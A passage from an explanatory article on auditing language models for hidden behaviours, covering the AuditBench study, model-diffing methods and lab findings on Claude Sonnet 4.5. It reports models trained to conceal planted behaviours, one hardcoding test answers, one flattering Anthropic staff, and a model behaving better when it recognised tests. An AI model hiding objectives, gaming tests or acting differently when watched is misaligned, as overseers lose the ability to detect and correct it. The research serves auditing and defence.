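Human auditors can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. Their benchmark contains 56 models, all built from Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA. Each of the 14 behaviours appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess to it.

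For that last step, the researchers searched for prompts that drew out confessions and had another model rewrite the answers to remove them. They fine-tuned half of the models on the rewritten answers. They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions, and these models confessed less often.

The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. The table shows how often one of the guesses was correct.

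| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Answers steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Many answers whose opening words the auditor had chosen | 51.6% |
| Many user messages written by the suspect model | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text by the suspect model | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. When the agent had the same techniques without this help, it often didn't use them, and its success rate was about 35%, no better than with chat alone. Steering towards honesty did harm because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

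Tools that examine the model's internals helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the simpler training against confession. They made little difference on the corresponding models trained on transcripts, and they lowered the success rate by almost 4 percentage points on models trained with KTO.

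These tools analysed only the suspect model, so the results don't measure how well a comparison with the base model would work. They do show that an auditor can have good evidence and still miss the behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming problems, but the auditing agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

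In a more successful case, a model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with features related to AI governance, although three other tools did better. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this. But when the suspect model was made to write user messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs. A model can therefore reveal the condition that triggers its behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what to ask.

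### Documents and transcripts

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applied comparisons with another model to the AuditBench models. One method, SVD rank truncation, keeps only the strongest piece of each weight difference:

ΔW → σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The method should isolate the planted behaviour if that behaviour is the strongest part of the change. It substantially improved on the best earlier results for models trained on documents, but stayed close to the baseline for those trained on transcripts.

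The study's other method, adversarial decoding, exaggerates the differences between the token scores of the fine-tuned model and a reference model. This produces words that the fine-tuned model would normally be very unlikely to write. The method performed as well as rank truncation, and it also worked without the base model when the researchers used a reference model with a safety prompt instead.

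The training data helps explain why training on documents makes a behaviour easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Training on them teaches the model a description of what it does and makes the words in that description more likely, so the model produces similar material when asked to continue plain text. Asking for continuations with many varied prompts succeeded 86.6% of the time on the document-trained models with the simpler training against confession, and 82.6% of the time on those with KTO.

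The transcripts showed the behaviour without necessarily naming it, and the model learned only from the assistant's answers. Half of the 6,000 transcripts were ordinary conversations, which taught the model to behave normally elsewhere. The strongest direction of the weight difference might therefore reflect an ordinary change in style. The training against confession added a second LoRA change, so the strongest direction could also come from that training. The study's abstract doesn't identify which explanation is right, but either would be a form of the dilution problem.

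Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with the simpler training against confession, but 22.2% of the time on transcript-trained models with KTO. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A detection rate measured on one kind of test model can therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another, even when the planted behaviour is the same. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that all their models are narrow fine-tunes and may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour arose more diffusely.

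Broad objectives may more often resemble the easier cases. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic found that training on demonstrations of good behaviour was often not enough to make a model behave well in very different situations. Documents about the model's principles and stories about AIs behaving well worked better. If the same is true of harmful objectives, the training that best makes an objective carry over to new situations may also leave the most readable trace. But a publisher could combine documents with demonstrations and train the model not to confess, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did.

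### What laboratories have found in their own models

A laboratory has the training data and can compare versions of a model from different stages of training. Anthropic did this before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's misalignment rate on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests.

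Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* uses a sparse autoencoder to compare versions of the model from early and late in post-training. On prompts meant to provoke misbehaviour, the features that had grown most included some for fake or suspicious content. When researchers suppressed the model's representations of being tested, it misbehaved more often, so part of its good score had depended on recognising the tests.

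The comparison found no hidden objective, but it did find a safety-relevant change that nobody had planted. Unlike most outside auditors, the researchers already knew what kind of situation to examine and could test whether the features they found affected behaviour.

Anthropic has since extended this kind of work. For Claude Opus 4.6, it also tried activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning and the effect of later training on what Anthropic calls the model's "transgressive" actions. In these analyses, Anthropic tracked behaviours it already knew to look for, which is easier than searching for an unknown objective.

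The weakness that Anthropic found in training on demonstrations of good behaviour may also affect harmful training. If so, an attempt to plant a broad objective through demonstrations might produce only narrow, conditional habits, and backdoors would be better stand-ins for a changed objective than they first appear. The weakness would also limit corrective training, which could remove a bad tendency in one context but leave it intact in others.
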